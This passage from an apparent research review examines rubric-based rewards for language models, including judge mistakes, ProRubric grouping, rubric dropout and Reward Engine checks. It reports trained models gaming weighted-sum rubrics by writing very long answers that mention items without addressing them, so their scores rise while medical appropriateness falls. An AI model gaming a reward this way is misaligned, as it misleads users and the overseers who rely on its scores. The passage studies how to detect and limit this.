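One study checked the judge used in training for mistakes each time it newly credited a model with satisfying a criterion. A credit counted as wrong if three stronger models all rejected it. With GPT-4o-mini as the training judge, the share of wrong credits rose from 39% to 65% on medical prompts and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In about a third of the 53,447 wrong credits, the criterion required two things and the answer contained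 only one.

A stronger judge did not fix the gaps in the rubrics. In the medical run with the stronger judge, evaluators who used the rubric preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts, while evaluators from the same three model families who did not see the rubric preferred the untrained model on 78.4%. The evaluators without the rubric found the trained model's answers more complete, but less accurate, less relevant and much less concise. Mahmoud and colleagues point to the weighting of the rubrics, in which items that reward an answer for containing something carried 90.2% of the weight and items that penalize errors or unwanted content carried 8.6%. They describe this evidence as correlational, and they trained only one model for each setting.

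Adding up rubric points can also cause problems, because an answer can make up for missing the most important item by satisfying several easy ones. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows this for medical advice. It measures coverage, which is the share of rubric points an answer earns, and appropriateness, which is the answer's score on physician-written criteria not used in training.

| Qwen3-4B | Coverage | Appropriateness |
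|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped criteria | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum answered "My baby has a fever" with almost 11,000 characters and met neither of the physicians' criteria for that case. Shortening the answers barely improved appropriateness. For writing and dialogue, however, evaluators without a rubric preferred the trained model.

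The fix, ProRubric, sorts the items into a few groups and awards a group's points only if the answer meets every item in it. Each group also has a failure clause, such as "delays urgent care", that cancels the group's points if it applies. Grouping the original items without rewording them recovered about a third of the loss in appropriateness. The full method recovered somewhat more, but the model still scored well below its untrained version on this measure.

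How the designer groups the criteria can change which answer scores higher. In the package example, if the designer groups the right room with privacy and the closing time with politeness, the curt answer with the right room scores 0.66 and the polite answer with the wrong room scores 0.34. If the designer instead groups the room with the closing time and privacy with politeness, the curt answer scores 0 and the polite one scores 0.41. Choosing the groups is as much a judgement about priorities as choosing the weights, so the owner should see the groups.

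ProRubric's judge also gives only one verdict per group, so an explanation can identify the failed group but not the failed item. The judge must therefore check several things at once, a task in which Mahmoud and colleagues found many mistakes. *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models* recommends items that are objective and cover one aspect each. A designer could follow both pieces of advice by having the judge mark each item separately and the program apply the grouping, though this would require more judgements.

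The most useful part of *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* for a task owner may be a test that shows what a reward encourages before any model is trained on it. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 medical cases and recorded how the reward changed. Under the weighted sum, mentioning a medical item without discussing it added 7.3 points, while deleting the key recommendation subtracted only 0.9, about as much as a harmless paraphrase changed the score.

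Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, try to make the rubric a less predictable target. At each training step, they leave out a random 30% to 50% of the items, the same ones for every answer to a prompt. Without dropout, a stronger judge's score for the model's medical answers peaked at 31.2% and then fell, while the training judge's score kept rising to 72%. Dropout slowed the decline but did not stop it. On scientific questions, the stronger judge's score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16 to 18 points with it. Late in training, dropout improved the average score by up to 7 points.

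Other work changes how the items count. *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory* (Yazdani, Souri and colleagues, 2026) treats the verdicts as evidence of one underlying quality, just as exam answers are evidence of a student's ability. An item counts for more if it distinguishes good answers from bad ones. This suits criteria that all point to the same quality. When an owner's criteria conflict, as speed and safety do, an item's statistical usefulness doesn't measure how much she cares about it. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) groups criteria by the abilities they require and trains weak abilities specifically, with gains of up to 7.43 points on scientific questions.

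People can also improve the items themselves. *RUBAS* (2026) compared rubrics for agent safety on 200 examples and found that the version people had revised was generally stricter than those language models had written. The paper takes this to mean that people mainly tighten criteria that are vague or too permissive.

### Checks that anyone can run again

A judge's verdict that an answer is accurate still has to be taken on trust. *Reward Engine* (Feng, Qi and colleagues, 2026) ties each criterion to a stored check that returns a verdict and the evidence for it. In the paper's example, a weekly report gives a completion rate of 92%, but the source data give 78%. The check recalculates the rate and returns "expected 78%, observed 92%: fail". *Reward Engine* also distinguishes a violated criterion from missing evidence and from a check that did not run.

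Language models draft the criteria from the task and a few first attempts, then write the checks. Before using the checks, the system tests them on examples that should pass, examples that should fail and near misses. It accepts a repair to a check only if the new version still correctly classifies every example the old one did. The checks then stay fixed while the agent revises its work, so a better result can't come from a change in the checks.

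Feng and colleagues tested the system on 50 office tasks and on 104 tasks from a second benchmark, Claw-Eval. The share of tasks that the agent completed in all three attempts rose from 45.0% to 54.0% on the office tasks and from 78.4% to 83.7% on Claw-Eval. The average score rose by 2.03 points on Claw-Eval (95% confidence interval 0.90 to 3.21) and by 1.16 points on the office tasks (−1.60 to 3.96), though the office gain may be due to chance. When the benchmark's own grader ranked one result above another, the checks either agreed or gave a tie in 82.3% and 80.5% of cases.

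The experiments used the checks to revise and select finished work, not to train a model, so it remains unknown how well the checks would withstand a model that learns to exploit them. Language models supplied the reference labels for the test examples, and nobody measured their accuracy. The method also makes many more model calls than a single attempt, and the paper doesn't compare it with other ways of using the same amount of compute. The checks cannot reveal a missing criterion if none of the models proposes it.

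### Records from statement to behaviour

An owner can look for missing criteria herself if somebody has recorded how each of her wishes was handled. When language models help to write a reward, *The Evidence Ladder* recommends a record that links a stakeholder's statement to a reward term, a constraint and the resulting behaviour, because fluent text can otherwise hide a disagreement. The review also recommends that designers document who chose the objective, whose outcomes count and which safety rules are absolute. Part of such a record for the delivery robot might look like this.

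| Owner's statement | Reward term or constraint | Observed in 100 deliveries |
|---|---|---|
| "Bring it quickly" | Reward of −1 per minute | 13.4 minutes on average |
| "Don't hit anything" | Limit of 0.5 expected collisions | 46 collisions |
| "Keep out of people's offices" | Ban on areas marked private | No entries, 4 deliveries abandoned |
| "Don't disturb meetings" | None | Not measured |
| None | Bonus for getting closer (learning hint) | Not applicable |

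The fourth row shows a criterion that was left out of the reward, and the fifth shows a reward term that the owner never asked for. The third shows what she gives up under the ban, which she may not have expected. If an explanation cites the limit on collisions, she can now trace it back to her own words and to a count that she can compare with the limit.

Several experiments support parts of such a record. Sukkerd and colleagues' participants were better at noticing wrong priorities when they saw explanations built on declared attributes. Mahmoud and colleagues could locate the judge's mistakes, which a single score would have hidden, because they had a verdict for every criterion. Feng and colleagues' agents produced better work when they had evidence for each failed check, although the experiment doesn't separate the effect of the evidence from the effect of a second attempt.

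None of these experiments compared task owners who had a complete record with owners who had none. Sukkerd and colleagues assigned priorities to their participants, and in the other two studies language models made the judgements. Researchers could test this directly by planting known faults in a reward, such as a mislabelled room, a weight that is far too low and a missing criterion, and giving the record to half of the owners. They would measure how many faults each group found and how long they took. The test would have to run long enough for the reward to change several times, since a record that nobody updates could make an outdated explanation look well supported.
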